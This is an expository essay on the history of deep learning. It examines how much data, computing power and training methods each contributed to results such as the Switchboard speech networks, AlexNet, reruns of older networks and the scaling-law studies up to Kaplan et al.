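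Hinton and colleagues, however, conclude in the joint paper that most of the gain came from two other sources, the neighbouring slices and a finer set of states. Older networks had usually predicted plain speech sounds, such as the 54 in the Berkeley system. The Switchboard network predicted 9,304 states, which distinguish, for example, a vowel after "k" from the same vowel after "m". All the networks in the table use the finer states, so the table cannot show what they contributed, which may explain part of the disagreement. But neighbouring slices were not new, since the Berkeley networks of 1998 already took in nine at a time. It is more plausible that the finer states and the extra layers set the new networks apart from the old. The gain measured for each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made, because a deep network may get more out of neighbouring slices than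 a shallow one does.

Pretraining, the method that had set all this off, improved the Switchboard result by less than one point.

The last row of the table attracted attention because the network matched a system trained on more than six times as much speech. That system also adapted to each speaker and combined several passes over the recording, while the network did neither. However, the system most directly comparable to the network, at 27.4%, was weaker than the best that Gaussian mixtures could do with 309 hours of speech. Broadcast news provides a fairer comparison with a fully tuned system. IBM used speaker adaptation in both of its systems there, and the network's lead shrank to 1.3 points.

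The groups that wrote the joint paper had an interest in its conclusion, though they were also comparing the networks with their own companies' best systems. Later work supported their conclusion. By 2013, Seide, in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the error reduction on Switchboard at over 40%.

Maas, Qi and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the new systems in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), using 300 and then 2,100 hours of telephone speech. They describe the systems as quite similar to the hybrids of twenty years earlier, but with more computing power, more speech data and better training techniques. The networks had 10 to 100 times as many parameters as the early ones. They also note that, on several speech tasks, networks with one hidden layer did worse than deeper networks of the same total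 size, which agrees with the Switchboard results.

### The image contest of 2012

The ImageNet contest gave every team the same 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and its top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The official results from ImageNet (2012) include these entries:

| Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
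|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra pictures | Convolutional networks (AlexNet) | 15.3% |
| Toronto, contest pictures only | Convolutional networks (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| ISI, from the University of Tokyo | Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA, 1 million features | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 27.1% |
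| Amsterdam | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 29.6% |
| Xerox and INRIA, 64,000 features | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 33.4% |

The like-for-like gap is between 16.4% and 26.2%, or almost ten points. People usually quote 15.3% instead of 16.4%, but the 15.3% entry also used ImageNet's full collection of 15 million pictures.

The losing teams were all refining much the same method, which Oxford described most clearly. Oxford's program took small patches from all over the picture and described each by the directions of its edges (a description called SIFT) and by its colours. It then compared these patches with 1,024 typical ones found in advance and recorded the average differences in a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector. Finally, a support vector machine for each category multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results. Labels affected only this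 last step, because people had designed the patch descriptions by hand.

The larger Xerox and INRIA system used a million features per picture and 1,000 categories, so it had to learn about a billion weights. AlexNet had 60 million, so it did not win by having more parameters. The usual explanation that it was "simply bigger" holds only in comparison with earlier neural networks.

Scale helped the old method too. Xerox and INRIA's error fell from 33.4% to 27.1% when they used 16 times as many features, although they also changed how they combined shape and colour. If every further 16-fold increase had cut the error by another fifth, matching AlexNet's 16.4% would have taken about 700 million features per picture, which nobody could have computed in 2012. The three best rival teams also finished within one point of each other, which suggests the method was near its limit.

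ImageNet's organisers compared the top two teams, AlexNet and ISI, category by category and found AlexNet ahead in nearly every one. AlexNet's biggest lead was 52 points, on weasels, while ISI's was 6, on fountains and jigsaw puzzles. In a second contest, programs also had to draw a box around the object. AlexNet won that too, with an error of 33.5% to Oxford's 50.0%, but it did badly on objects that were hard to locate. Oxford beat it by 65 points on volleyballs and 69 on bearskin hats. Oxford's detector had been built to search a picture for objects, whereas AlexNet processed the whole picture at once.

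### Inside AlexNet

AlexNet takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and has eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional, and some of them pass on only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, a step called max-pooling. The last three connect every unit to every unit in the layer before. They hold well over nine-tenths of the parameters. The output layer has 1,000 units, and a formula called softmax turns their sums x₁, x₂ and so on into probabilities:

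p_i = exp(x_i) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(x₁₀₀₀))

Alex Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so he split it between the two.

The hidden units are ReLUs, whose slope is 1 whenever they are on. The error signal shrank to a millionth of its original strength in the chain of ten sigmoid units with weights of 1, but it would keep its full strength through ten active ReLUs with the same weights. Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton tested this change, which replaces one line of the program, on a smaller network with smaller pictures. The network reached a training error of 25% about six times faster with ReLUs than with S-shaped units. By Schmidhuber's rule, computing takes about four years to become six times cheaper.

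Widrow's old rule of ten examples per weight would have required 600 million pictures to train AlexNet, 500 times as many as the contest supplied. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used two main methods to limit overfitting.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used data augmentation to get more training examples from each picture. They shrank the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random patches of 224 by 224, half of them mirrored. With 32 × 32 positions for a patch and two mirror images, each picture has 2,048 versions. These are very alike, so they help much less than 2,048 times as many pictures would. The researchers also varied the colours slightly. The computer's main processor made the new versions while the graphics cards were training on the previous batch, so augmentation added no training time.

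The other was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in two of the large final layers for each training example. Because any particular unit may be off, each one has to be useful in combination with many different sets of others. After training, the program keeps all the units on and halves their outputs to compensate. If a unit receives 4 from one unit and 2 from another when both are on, it receives 3 on average during training and (4 + 2) × 0.5 = 3 afterwards. Dropout improved accuracy but required more computation, since it roughly doubled the number of passes that training needed.

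The Toronto team also measured what some of the parts were worth. Top-1 error allows a single guess.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove one of the middle convolutional layers | Top-1 error about 2 points higher |
| Halve the convolutional layers, to fit one card | Top-1 error 1.7 points higher, top-5 error 1.2 points higher |
| Leave out the colour variations | Top-1 error more than 1 point higher |
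| Average five networks instead of using one | Top-5 error falls from 18.2% to 16.4% |
| Train first on all 15 million ImageNet pictures, with one extra layer | Top-5 error falls from 18.2% to 16.6% |

Removing a convolutional layer noticeably harms the network's performance, even though each one holds only around 1% of the parameters. This fits the Switchboard result, where depth mattered even with the number of parameters held fixed.

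The test of extra data gives only limited evidence of how much data mattered. Training on over twelve times as many pictures improved the score by 1.6 points, but the network also had an extra layer, and most of the new pictures showed things outside the contest's 1,000 categories. This result does not show that data hardly mattered. The team did not publish results for the same network trained on a tenth or a hundredth of the contest pictures.

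None of these small improvements comes close to explaining the ten-point gap between AlexNet and the runner-up. A single network trained only on the contest pictures had an error of 18.2% on held-out pictures, about eight points lower than the runner-up's error in the contest. AlexNet would still have won easily if any one of the improvements had been left out.

### Same pictures, different everything else

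The losing teams had the same 1.2 million ImageNet pictures as AlexNet, so the pictures alone did not decide the contest. A dataset that large may still have been necessary for AlexNet to win, since the network might have lost to Fisher vectors on one a hundred times smaller. A contest on a single dataset can't rule this out.

Smaller contests suggest that networks did not always need 1.2 million pictures. Between May 2011 and September 2012, Dan Ciresan's networks, which also ran on graphics cards, won four image competitions. One of these, on German traffic signs, had fewer than 40,000 training pictures. However, traffic signs are much easier to recognize than the objects in ImageNet, because every stop sign has the same design. Speech recognition provides stronger evidence, because neural networks won there with 24 and 50 hours of recordings.

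The effect of computing power is harder to judge, because it cannot be separated from the effect of AlexNet's method. Without graphics cards, the team would have had to use a smaller network or wait months for each result. Without ReLUs, six days of training might have become five weeks. Dropout let the team use a network that would otherwise have been too big for its data, but it required more computing. The team also created extra training data through augmentation, which most of its rivals did not describe doing. AlexNet therefore differed from its rivals in its method, its computing power and its use of the shared images. The error rates of 16.4% and 26.2% are not enough to determine how much each difference contributed to the ten-point gap.

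The contest is strong evidence against one version of the hardware explanation, that cheap computing was enough by itself. If it had been, someone should have been able to reach a similar score with Fisher vectors by using more computing power, but the Xerox and INRIA figures suggest that this would have required an absurd amount of computation.

### The doubts of 2012

Krizhevsky presented the results to a full room in Florence in October 2012. According to Understanding AI, LeCun afterwards called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Others in the room were impressed but unconvinced. They asked whether other laboratories could repeat the result or whether it depended on Krizhevsky's skill. They also wondered, reasonably given AlexNet's trouble with volleyballs, whether a network that could name the main object in a picture would be any good at locating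 several objects.

The 2013 contest dealt with the first doubt. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists convolutional networks from New York University, Adobe and a team called CognitiveVision, all with errors of about 16%. The New York University and Adobe entries used no outside pictures. Oxford, which had an error of 27.0% in 2012 using Fisher vectors, combined a convolutional network with a layered version of its own method in 2013 and reduced its error to 15.2%, also without outside pictures. Oxford's improvement is in some ways better evidence than AlexNet's victory, because the team had no history of championing neural networks and knew the older method as well as anyone.

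Neural networks took a little longer to succeed at finding objects within pictures. Ross Girshick and others at Berkeley built R-CNN, which picks out regions of a picture that might contain an object and runs an AlexNet-style network on each. They trained the network first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC, the field's standard detection test, which was too small to train such a network from scratch. R-CNN beat the best earlier detectors, which answered the sceptics on a test they used themselves. The method also let laboratories with small datasets use what a network had learned from a large one.

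Within a few years, researchers who repeated the AlexNet work had found that deeper networks generally performed even better. They also found that dropout, which had seemed essential in 2012, mattered less once they had newer ways to keep training stable.

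## Old networks rerun with new data, new computers and new methods

A researcher who reruns an old network can change its data, computer and training method one at a time. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the usual view that the early networks lacked data and computing power. The reruns support this view, but they also suggest that some changes to the training method that need little extra computing power would have helped a lot even in 1989.

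### The zip-code network, 33 years later

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 zip-code network and described the results in a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. Training took 90 seconds on his laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the original three days on a Sun workstation. Training on an Nvidia A100, a far more powerful chip, was slower than on the laptop, probably because such a small network, trained on one digit at a time, left most of the chip idle. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a set of teaching notebooks, lets students repeat the exercise.

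The copy is not exact. The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy took digits from MNIST, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels, and drew 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The 1989 paper does not explain how the Bell Labs group chose the starting weights or how it connected two of the layers, so he had to guess both. His network misread 82 test digits, compared with about 100 for the original on its own test set.

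He then added modern methods one after another. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Passes through the data | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Softmax output, with an error measure to match | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the digits by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

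With the softmax output, the network fit every training digit but did slightly worse on new ones because it overfit. The biggest improvement came from shifting the digits, a simple kind of data augmentation. Karpathy found that extra training passes without the shifts did not help much. He also found that ReLUs alone made little difference to this network, so dropout probably accounts for most of the improvement in the last step.

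Shifting a digit by one pixel required no new mathematics. Sixty passes through the training data would have taken the Sun workstation about eight days, which was feasible for a laboratory that later waited three weeks for a single run.

Next, Karpathy went back to the 1989 methods and trained on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many as before. The network misread 54 test digits. With the larger dataset and the modern methods together, it misread 24.

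### Sharing out the credit

The two changes together removed 58 of the 82 mistakes. How many of those should the methods get credit for? If the methods come first, they remove 50 mistakes and the extra data only 8. If the data come first, they remove 28, which leaves 30 for the methods. A Shapley decomposition, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages over every possible order:

| Order | Credit to methods | Credit to data |
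|---|---|---|
| Methods first | 82 − 32 = 50 | 32 − 24 = 8 |
| Data first | 54 − 24 = 30 | 82 − 54 = 28 |
| Average | 40 | 18 |

Methods get 69% of the credit. Measuring each step as a ratio instead of a difference gives 71%, so the split hardly depends on that choice. This way of dividing credit requires a result for every combination of causes. Karpathy had the four runs needed for two causes, but three causes would need eight runs and ten would need 1,024.

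The average does not show that the effects of methods and data overlapped. Methods alone removed 50 mistakes and data alone removed 28, a total of 78, but together they removed 58. Both changes reduced overfitting, so each removed fewer mistakes when the other had already been made.

I would not lean on the 40 and the 18 very heavily.

The run with more data also trained for longer, making 100 passes through 50,000 digits, or 5 million presentations, against 168,000 in the baseline. This required 30 times the arithmetic and would have taken the Sun workstation three months, so some of the improvement credited to data was due to computing power.

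How augmentation is classified matters even more. Karpathy counted it as a method, but its purpose is to imitate a larger dataset, and it accounted for 29 of the 50 mistakes that the methods removed. Counting it as data would probably give data the larger share, though he did not do the runs needed to work out the new split. The numbers are also small enough that chance alone could explain the difference between 32 mistakes and 24, and Karpathy judged every change on the same 2,007 digits.

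The network also kept its original size of about 10,000 parameters, so a faster computer only trained the same network sooner. Karpathy's breakdown of the gains therefore credits none of them to computing power. But he expected further gains to need a larger network, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually get stuck without a bigger computer.

### Plain networks, distorted digits and a graphics card

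The MNIST record of 2010 is a better test of computing power. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) deliberately used an old-fashioned design. Every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, with no convolution, and the units had S-shaped activation functions. The weights started out random and were trained by ordinary backpropagation, without pretraining.

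They trained five networks on a gaming card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than a normal processor:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best network had 12 million weights, or about 200 for every MNIST training digit, four times AlexNet's ratio. To prevent overfitting, the researchers distorted all 60,000 digits in new ways before each pass. They rotated, stretched and slanted them, and added wobbles that imitate the small involuntary movements of a writer's hand. The researchers report more than 10¹⁵ weight changes per network. For a network of this size, that works out at some 80 million distorted digits, or more than 1,300 versions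 of each original.

The network set a record by misclassifying only 35 test digits, but the best earlier methods had misclassified 39 and 40, and a gap that small could easily be luck. Comparing it with an older plain network is more informative. In 2003, a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, also trained on distorted digits, misclassified 70, twice as many as the new network, which was bigger and deeper but of the same basic kind.

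The best network would have needed about six months of training on an ordinary processor of 2010. Cireşan and colleagues say that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, so the same training would have taken at least ten years. This is the strongest evidence that computing power mattered more than collecting data, since the digits and the training method were both available in the 1990s. But smaller gains were possible even then, because the networks got below 1% error in under two hours on a graphics card, equivalent to roughly two months on a 1990s processor.

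The distortions also relied on human knowledge. A slanted 1 can look like a 7, so the researchers rotated and slanted 1s and 7s less than the other digits. Computing power can replace collected data only where people know which changes to an example leave the right answer the same.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) improved on the group's MNIST result by combining several networks, each trained on digits adjusted differently for width or slant. The group soon moved on to harder pictures. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011) describes convolutional networks with an error rate of 19.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. This was the best published result at the time. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and the traffic-sign contest that Cireşan's networks won had even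 fewer.

### Was layer-wise pretraining needed?

Cireşan's networks did well without pretraining, but he had a fast graphics card and could generate as many distorted digits as he needed. A Montreal group that had helped develop pretraining wanted to know why deep networks with random starting weights usually failed.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) watched the units during training. One task used computer-drawn pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. They could generate as many pictures as they liked, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

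Networks of sigmoid units still failed. At the start of training, the values in the last hidden layer are useless because they come from random weights. The output layer does better by ignoring them, so training pushes them towards zero. A sigmoid is almost flat where its output is near zero, and this cuts off the error signal to every layer below. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 rounds of training, but one with five never did. An S-curve running from −1 to 1 is steepest where its output is zero, so the signal still gets through.

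The usual starting weights caused a separate problem. When a unit adds up n inputs, the variance of the sum is n times the variance of the weights, times that of the inputs. The common recipe drew weights evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives them a variance of 1/(3n). The variance of the signal therefore fell to a third at each layer, and to 1/243 after five. Glorot and Bengio proposed a wider range:

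from −√6/√(n_in + n_out) to √6/√(n_in + n_out)

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the layers on either side of the weights. If both layers have n units, the initial weights have a variance of 1/n and the signal keeps its strength, at least at the start of training. For layers of 1,000 units, the range of the initial weights widens from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

| Units and starting weights | Error on shapes | Error on MNIST | Error on CIFAR-10 |
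|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% |
| S-curve from −1 to 1, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| S-curve from −1 to 1, new weights | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% |

Random guessing among the nine combinations of shapes would be wrong about 89% of the time, so the sigmoid network had learned very little from unlimited data. But the amount of data also mattered. When Glorot and Bengio gave the best kind of network only 100,000 pictures of shapes, its error was 50.5%, compared with 59.5% for a support vector machine. The deep network needed both better methods and plenty of data, whereas in Karpathy's small network better methods reduced the benefit of more data.

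The new starting weights closed a good part of the gap between networks with and without pretraining. ReLUs closed most of the rest. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, trained networks both ways on four sets of images:

| Images | Training examples | ReLU, pretrained | ReLU, not pretrained | S-curve, pretrained | S-curve, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
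| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% | 1.16% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% | 50.79% | 52.62% |
| NORB toys | 233,000 | 16.46% | 16.40% | 17.66% | 19.29% |
| Distorted characters | 82 million | 32.86% | 32.64% | 35.89% | 36.46% |

With ReLUs, pretraining made no useful difference on the two larger datasets. Glorot and colleagues report almost no improvement on any of the datasets, which slightly overstates it, since pretraining removed about a sixth of the errors on MNIST. When they hid most of the labels on the NORB pictures, pretraining helped a lot, and its advantage disappeared as they put the labels back. It also helped on restaurant reviews, where they had 10,000 reviews with star ratings and 300,000 without. Pretraining seems to have made up for a shortage of labels more than it solved the difficulty of training deep networks.

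The CIFAR-10 networks still misclassified half the photographs in the same year that Cireşan's group reached a 19.5% error rate with convolutional networks. The two groups' training differed in other ways, but the choice of network design probably mattered far more than pretraining.

In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) studied some of the deepest networks then published, with 7 to 11 layers. These were autoencoders, which are trained to compress a picture into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had used pretraining for these networks in 2006. By 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Dumitru Erhan had beaten their result on the 11-layer network, using Glorot and Bengio's starting weights and plain gradient descent.

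Sutskever and colleagues added momentum, a method from 1964. Each weight has a velocity v, which carries over from step to step:

v = μ × (previous v) − ε × slope

new weight = old weight + v

Here ε is the step size and μ is a number below 1. If the slope stays the same, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their size without momentum, which is 10 times for μ = 0.9 and 100 times for μ = 0.99. If the slope keeps changing sign, its contributions mostly cancel. Momentum therefore speeds up progress along a long, gentle valley without making the weights swing from side to side.

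On pictures of faces, the reconstruction error was 36.4 without momentum, 15.3 with the momentum coefficient μ at 0.9 and 9.3 with μ at 0.999. A variant called Nesterov's accelerated gradient, which measures the slope at the point the velocity is about to reach, cut the error to 7.7 with μ at 0.999. The best result from a much more complicated method was 7.5. These errors were measured on the training pictures, so they show that a deep network can be trained from random starting weights, but not that it will do well on new pictures. The networks used ordinary sigmoid units, so ReLUs were not essential either if the starting weights were carefully chosen.

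Researchers had studied momentum thoroughly in the 1990s and mostly lost interest. Their theory dealt with the last stage of training, when the noise in each small batch cancels momentum's benefit, but deep networks spend most of their time in the stage before that. This supports Hinton's remark about stupid starting weights and suggests that knowledge was part of what was missing. Gaining that knowledge still took computing power, because each of these runs processed 150 million examples, equal to 2,500 passes through MNIST, and the researchers had to try many settings.

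In speech recognition, Maas and colleagues report that other groups had found starting from random weights nearly as good as pretraining, although they did not repeat the comparison themselves. Their own experiments on 2,100 hours of telephone speech show that training details could matter a great deal. In a network with 36 million parameters and five hidden layers, raising the momentum from the usual 0.9 to 0.99 cut the word error rate from 22.8% to 20.6%. Making the network eleven times larger cut it only to 19.1%. Depth had a larger effect than either change. At the original size, a network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 25.8%, compared with 21.4% for a network with three.

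### Plain networks and twelve million photographs

Cireşan's plain networks worked on digits, which are centred in the picture. Photographs are harder for plain networks, which have no information about which pixels are neighbours. Such a network would do equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested whether enough data could make up for this missing information.

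Only the wiring of their networks was old. The networks used ReLUs and a training method published that year. They also used two newer techniques that keep the signal steady in deep networks: rescaling the values in each layer, and adding each block's input to its output. Some of the networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Others trained first on 12 million labelled photographs from the full ImageNet collection. This first stage was ordinary training with labels, not layer-wise pretraining. The 2011 result from Glorot and colleagues is a rough baseline.

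| Network | Photographs used first | Augmentation | Correct on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2011 | None | No | 49% |
| Plain, 2023 | None | No | 58% |
| Plain, 2023 | None | Yes | 75% |
| Plain, 2023 | 12 million | No | 70% |
| Plain, 2023 | 12 million | Yes | 92% |
| Plain, 2023, twice as deep | 12 million | Yes | 94% |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network | None | Yes | 93% |

Twelve years of better training methods added about nine points. Augmentation then improved the plain network more than 12 million extra photographs did without it. Bachmann and colleagues explain that augmentation not only adds images but also teaches the network that an object stays the same when it moves, which is built into a convolutional network. The ResNet, trained on only CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, matched a plain network trained on 240 times as many.

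Extra data did not close the gap everywhere. On the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest, the best plain network was right 51.5% of the time, even with its answers averaged over 100 crops of each picture. The ResNet scored 69.7%, but it used full-size pictures, while the plain networks used versions shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

All of this needed only one graphics card. A pass through the 12 million photographs took the larger network about 450 seconds, so 800 passes took about 100 hours, slightly less than Cireşan's best network had spent on digits in 2010. Bachmann and colleagues also found that, with ten times as much computing power, a plain network does best with about 4.5 times as many pictures and 2.2 times as many parameters. For transformers, the best split is about 3.2 times as many of each.

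## Experiments that vary data, model size and computing power

The reruns of old networks compared only a handful of settings. In a scaling experiment, researchers train the same kind of network dozens or hundreds of times, increasing its data, parameters or training compute a hundredfold or more. They then fit a curve to the errors and use it to estimate how much ten times the data would reduce the error, and whether a bigger network would reduce it as much.

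### Straight lines on a logarithmic graph

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured such curves at Baidu, the Chinese search company, using about 50 years of GPU time. For each task they took one of the best published designs, shuffled the training set and drew samples from it, each roughly twice as large as the last. They tried networks of many sizes on each sample and kept the one that did best on held-out examples.

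Once there was enough data, the errors followed a power law:

error = k / m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, and k and β are measured. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and β is its steepness. If β is 0.3, ten times the data halves the error. A network that gets 20% wrong with 1,000 examples would get 10% wrong with 10,000, 5% with 100,000 and 2.5% with a million. Each halving covers the same distance on the graph, but the first takes 9,000 more examples and the third takes 900,000. If part of the error is unavoidable, only the rest, the reducible error, shrinks in this way.

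| Task | β | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, five guesses allowed | 0.488 | 33% | 4 times |
| Photographs, one guess | 0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
| Speech, characters wrong | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| German to English translation | 0.128 | 74% | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 81% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 86% | 39,000 times |

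The last two rows use the language-model loss instead of an error rate. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so this loss has a minimum above zero, and no amount of data may be enough to halve it. Even so, the values in the table differ greatly. Older theory had predicted a β of 0.5 or 1. It is still unclear why the loss follows a power law at all, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

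These lines come from networks that were made larger as the data increased, and a network of fixed size stops following the line early. In the speech tests, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860. That is 100 to 140 hours per million parameters, close to the 111 hours implied by the ratio that Ellis and Morgan had recommended in 1999. For next-word prediction, ten times the text required about five times the parameters, and therefore about fifty times the arithmetic. A laboratory with more data but no more computing power would soon have stopped benefiting from the extra data.

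If AlexNet's 16.4% error in the 2012 ImageNet contest had followed the same line as the photograph figures, it would have risen to the runner-up's 26.2% with about 460,000 training pictures instead of 1.2 million, and to around 50% with a tenth of the pictures. This is a loose estimate, because Hestness and colleagues measured a later design, AlexNet's data augmentation probably made it less sensitive to a shortage of pictures, and its rivals would also have done worse with fewer. But it suggests that a large part of AlexNet's lead depended on the size of ImageNet.

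### Three hundred million photographs

For five years after AlexNet, researchers built bigger image networks but kept training them on the same million or so pictures. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained networks on a Google collection of 300 million. Software had chosen the labels from web pages and users' behaviour, and about a fifth of them were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses were labelled "tortoise".

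Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer convolutional network on this collection or on samples of it, then trained it further to find objects in a separate set of photographs called COCO. The score, out of 100, is higher when the network finds the right objects and draws tight boxes around them. It rose by roughly the same number of points each time the collection grew by the same factor, from 10 million pictures to 300 million. Sun and colleagues describe this relation as logarithmic. Hestness and colleagues find that curious, since a power law would bend slightly, though the two are hard to tell apart over a thirtyfold range.

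The paper is usually cited as evidence for data. Its own figures are less simple, because the larger collections also got more training. Multiplying the number of training steps by the 32 pictures in each step gives the third column here:

| First-stage training pictures | Passes through them | Pictures processed | Score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 3 | 3 million | 22.2 |
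| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 150 | 160 million | 34.5 |
| Google sample, 30 million | 4 | about 120 million | 31.9 |
| Google, 300 million | 1.3 | 384 million | 35.0 |
| Google, 300 million | 4 | 1.15 billion | 36.8 |

Fifty times as much training on the same ImageNet pictures added 12 points. When both networks had processed a similar number of pictures, the one trained on the sample of 30 million scored lower than the one trained on ImageNet, even though the sample was 25 times as large. ImageNet's clean labels may account for some of the difference. The full collection left room for more training. The ImageNet network had already made 150 passes through its data, while the network trained on the full collection was still improving when the researchers ran out of time, after two months on 50 graphics chips. They think they underestimated the value of data because they had copied most of their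 settings from work with a million pictures.

Network size also mattered. The extra pictures added 3 points for a network with 152 layers but only 1.9 for one with 50. An earlier group had seen no further gain when it reached 100 million pictures, and Sun and colleagues suspect its networks were too small. Google later enlarged the collection to nearly 3 billion pictures. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that networks trained on the larger collection were better even before they had processed 300 million pictures, so the improvement can't have come only from repeating pictures less often.

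### Were the early networks just guessing?

Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions. With too little data, a network does no better than guessing. With more data, its error falls as a power law, until wrong labels or inputs that don't contain the answer keep it from falling further. If the networks of the 1980s and 1990s were stuck in the first region, that would explain why people gave up on them.

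The early digit and speech networks were not in the first region, where networks do little better than guessing. Guessing gets nine digits in ten wrong, while the 1989 zip-code network got one in twenty wrong. In Karpathy's rerun, the gain from using more digits gives a β of about 0.22, although that run also trained for longer. At Bell Labs, Cortes and colleagues got usable learning curves from both single-layer and deeper networks. The Berkeley speech networks improved by about a tenth with each doubling. The AT&T network that predicted telephone faults did only slightly better than guessing, but the lowest error it could reach was high, so it was much nearer the third region than the first.

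In tests by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, networks trained on fewer than about 25 photographs per category did little better than guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Caltech 101, the dataset Li had built before ImageNet, exceeded that number, with about 90 pictures per category, but it had only 9,000 pictures in total, compared with the 25,000 needed for 25 in each of 1,000 categories. Because the tests always used 1,000 categories, they don't show whether the number per category or the total matters. Deep networks for photographs may well have been near the guessing region until ImageNet, while networks for digits had left it by 1989.

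Hestness and colleagues found that poor starting weights or badly chosen training settings could also leave a network doing no better than guessing, even with plenty of data. The same thing had happened to Glorot and Bengio's sigmoid network, despite its unlimited supply of shapes. A researcher in 1995 who watched a deep network fail could not easily tell whether it needed more examples or better starting weights.

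### Parameters or tokens?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI took the method much further in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss fell in proportion to 1/N^0.076, where N is the number of parameters. When only data was limited, it fell in proportion to 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of tokens. Doubling the parameters therefore reduced the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data reduced it by about 6%.

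The shape of the network hardly mattered. With the number of parameters held fixed, a fortyfold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few percent. Extra layers had helped a lot in the speech tests of 2011, but those networks had started from a single hidden layer. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, too, networks with fewer than two layers fell off the trend. The first few layers matter a great deal, but after that the loss depends mostly on the network's size.

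Larger networks also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, contrary to the old rules of thumb. This makes the choice between data and parameters harder. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a fixed computing budget forces that choice, as it had for the Berkeley speech group. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as the 0.73 power of the budget and the best D as the 0.27 power. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens.

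*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice looks odd given their own exponents, since doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. The mismatch arises because they derived the advice from a separate formula for training time. In that formula, the loss from stopping early shrinks very fast, in inverse proportion to the number of steps raised to the power 0.76, so a short run removes most of it and model size becomes the main limit.

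The advice was influential. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

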